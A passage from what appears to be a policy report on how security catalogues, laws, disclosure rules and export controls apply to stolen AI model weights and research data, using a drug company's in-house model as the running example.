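| OWASP language-model list, 2025 | Only copying through queries | Only disclosure by an application or its answers |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Covered | Covered if used for training |
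| NIST *AI 100-2* | Only extraction through queries | Only what queries reveal |
| NIST *SP 800-218A* | Covered | Covered if used for training |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mentioned in guidance | General controls on data |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Covered as a valuable file | Covered as a valuable file |

Most of these documents cover assay data poorly because they treat data mainly as an input to a model, and a drug company may never have used some of its results for training. A security team that protects "training data" could overlook the spreadsheet that records why chemists abandoned a target.

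None of these catalogues has an entry for what a rival does with a stolen model or stolen data, such as using records of failed experiments to avoid repeating them. They also offer little beyond general advice on suppliers and contracts for dealing with a partner that keeps using data after its permission ends. These omissions are understandable in catalogues of attacks on computer systems, but a company could address every entry and still have no plan for finding out whether someone is using its research.

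### Laws that require security

| Law | What it covers | Security duty | Drug company's in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI for listed uses, such as hiring and some medical devices | Resistance to attacks, including attacks on confidentiality | No, if used only for research |
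| California's SB 53 | The largest models and their developers | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | No |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors | Security measures suited to the risk, for all their systems | Yes, indirectly |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number is

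calculations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a chemical language model with ten million weights on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations, roughly 170 million times below the threshold. Such a model is also not general-purpose. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. That exclusion would no longer apply if, for example, a company adapted its model to choose treatments for patients.

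A drug company is more likely to come close to being covered by these rules if it fine-tunes someone else's large model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company generally counts as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand molecules would use a tiny fraction of that.

The Act's voluntary code of practice gives more detail for the developers the Act does cover. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Like the AI companies' own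 frameworks, the code addresses public danger rather than commercial value.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The law lets them choose the level of security, but they can be fined for breaking their own framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

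No US federal law sets a general duty to secure model weights. In spring 2026 the White House told federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers about foreign distillation and to help them strengthen their defences. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* describes a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify and sanction those who copy American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that also recommends sharing threat information and penalising illicit extraction. These measures are aimed mainly at the people who take models or at helping owners who want help, and none would make an owner's poor security a violation.

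The EU's NIS2 Directive is the law most relevant to the example, though it was not drafted with AI models in mind. It covers critical sectors, including companies that research, develop or manufacture medicines. They must manage risks to their computer systems with measures such as access control, encryption and checks on suppliers. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The required security measures also protect a model stored on those systems, but the directive does not require the company to guard it more closely than other files, such as payroll records.

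### Whether the company must tell anyone

Most breach-notification laws apply to personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Every US state also has a breach-notification law, typically covering details such as Social Security and bank account numbers. A chemical structure is not personal data, so the theft in the example would not trigger any of these laws.

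In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could recover information about patients from a stolen model's weights, the company may have to report the loss of the model itself. This could matter for models of gene activity built from patient samples.

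Three other sets of rules can require disclosure of purely commercial losses:

| Rule | Trigger | Who is told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident, such as one that could cause severe disruption or financial loss | National authority or response team: early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report about a month later |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | The public, within four business days of that judgement |
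| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Inside information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price | The public, as soon as possible |

The EU's NIS2 Directive is the law most likely to apply to a large European drug company. But the reports that companies file under it go to the authorities, and competitors, investors and research partners may never see them. Companies also have some room to argue that a copied model has not caused a significant loss, since they rarely know whether anyone will use the copy.

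Whether the theft must be disclosed to investors depends heavily on the size of the company. In the earlier worked example, a drug programme worth $500 million lost at most $200 million if a rival used the stolen data. That loss is 0.2% of the value of a $100 billion company, whose shareholders might reasonably not care, but a quarter of the value of a company worth $800 million, about what Iambic Therapeutics was worth when it listed. The SEC also expects companies to consider effects that are hard to measure, such as damage to reputation or competitiveness.

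Companies also have some discretion over when they disclose. The SEC's four days start when a company decides that the incident is material, not when it finds the intruder, although it must decide without unreasonable delay. EU rules let a company postpone an announcement to protect its legitimate interests if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that it can keep the information confidential. That condition is hard to meet when an extortion group is threatening to publish the files.

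Foreign companies that the SEC classes as foreign private issuers, as Novo Nordisk has long been, have a lighter disclosure duty. They mainly pass on to US investors what they have already disclosed elsewhere. Novo Nordisk's public statements do not mention models, but given this lighter duty, the omission is not evidence that the company broke a disclosure rule or that no models were stolen. Even a full SEC disclosure would not have to list the stolen files, since the rule covers the material aspects of an incident and its likely effects.

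In the example, a large listed drug company in Europe would probably have to report the theft to a national authority and might not have to tell anyone else. A private US start-up would probably have no general legal duty to tell anyone if the stolen files contained no personal data. Its contracts might still require it to warn partners whose data the intruder copied.

### Letters from Congress

Because the law requires so little disclosure, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI developers in April 2026. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights, how it screens staff with privileged access, and whether it would notify the government of a theft. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals have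 access to weights. Axios gives 20 May as the deadline for replies, but the letter gives 26 May.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent a broader request in the autumn. The only available report of it is CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a short item dated 1 October on a Chinese financial news site. It says Khanna wrote to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, asking for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to obtain weights illegally and for details of the companies' current protections.

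According to CFi.CN, Khanna argued that stolen weights could threaten global security and instantly weaken the US lead in technology. He added that national security and economic prospects had never depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few firms. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had told Khanna's committee that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China decides to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. Mahmood's assessment agrees with RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve its highest security level.

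No company appears to have published a reply to Khanna as of early December. A letter from a member of the minority party cannot compel one, and companies have reasons not to reply. Attackers could learn from a list of failed attempts which methods a company can detect, and disclosing a successful theft would alarm customers. Replies could still be useful, because there are no public figures on how often anyone tries to steal weights, and estimates of the risk rely largely on expert opinion. CFi.CN describes the theft of complete weights as fairly rare, but companies have no duty to report it, so nobody outside them can check.

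None of the named recipients of either set of letters is a drug company.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or gives such technology to a foreign citizen inside the country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

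The department returned to the idea on 12 June 2026, this time for two particular models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department told Anthropic the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

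The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it without creating a general rule. The order's legal basis is open to question because Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on its servers and never receive the weights, and the Commerce Department had earlier advised that access to software on a provider's computers is generally a service, not an export. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption in Zimmermann (2026), *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. The United States therefore appears to control weights case by case, with no standing list of models that need a licence.

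An export licence requirement works only if the exporter applies for a licence. A developer that wants to sell abroad will usually do so, because the government can reach its offices, revenue and employees, but an intruder who copies the weights will not. Exporting controlled weights without a licence would be a further crime, but it would add little to the theft charges against someone like Linwei Ding and would not help to catch an anonymous hacker overseas. The rules also stop applying in practice once weights are public because, as Khawam points out, a developer that publishes its weights loses control of them.

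Export controls can still make theft harder indirectly. If a developer keeps its weights out of foreign data centres, there are fewer places to steal them from. Identity checks strict enough to exclude foreign users would also make distillation through fake accounts harder. But these benefits come from better security, which the government could require directly without restricting lawful customers.

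The June order also had drawbacks for the country that imposed it. In August, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter reporting that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and warning that customers who see American models as unreliable may switch to Chinese ones. Anthropic restored the two models on 1 July. A drug company that used them lawfully in its research lost access for 19 days, while a thief with a copy of the weights could have kept using them throughout.
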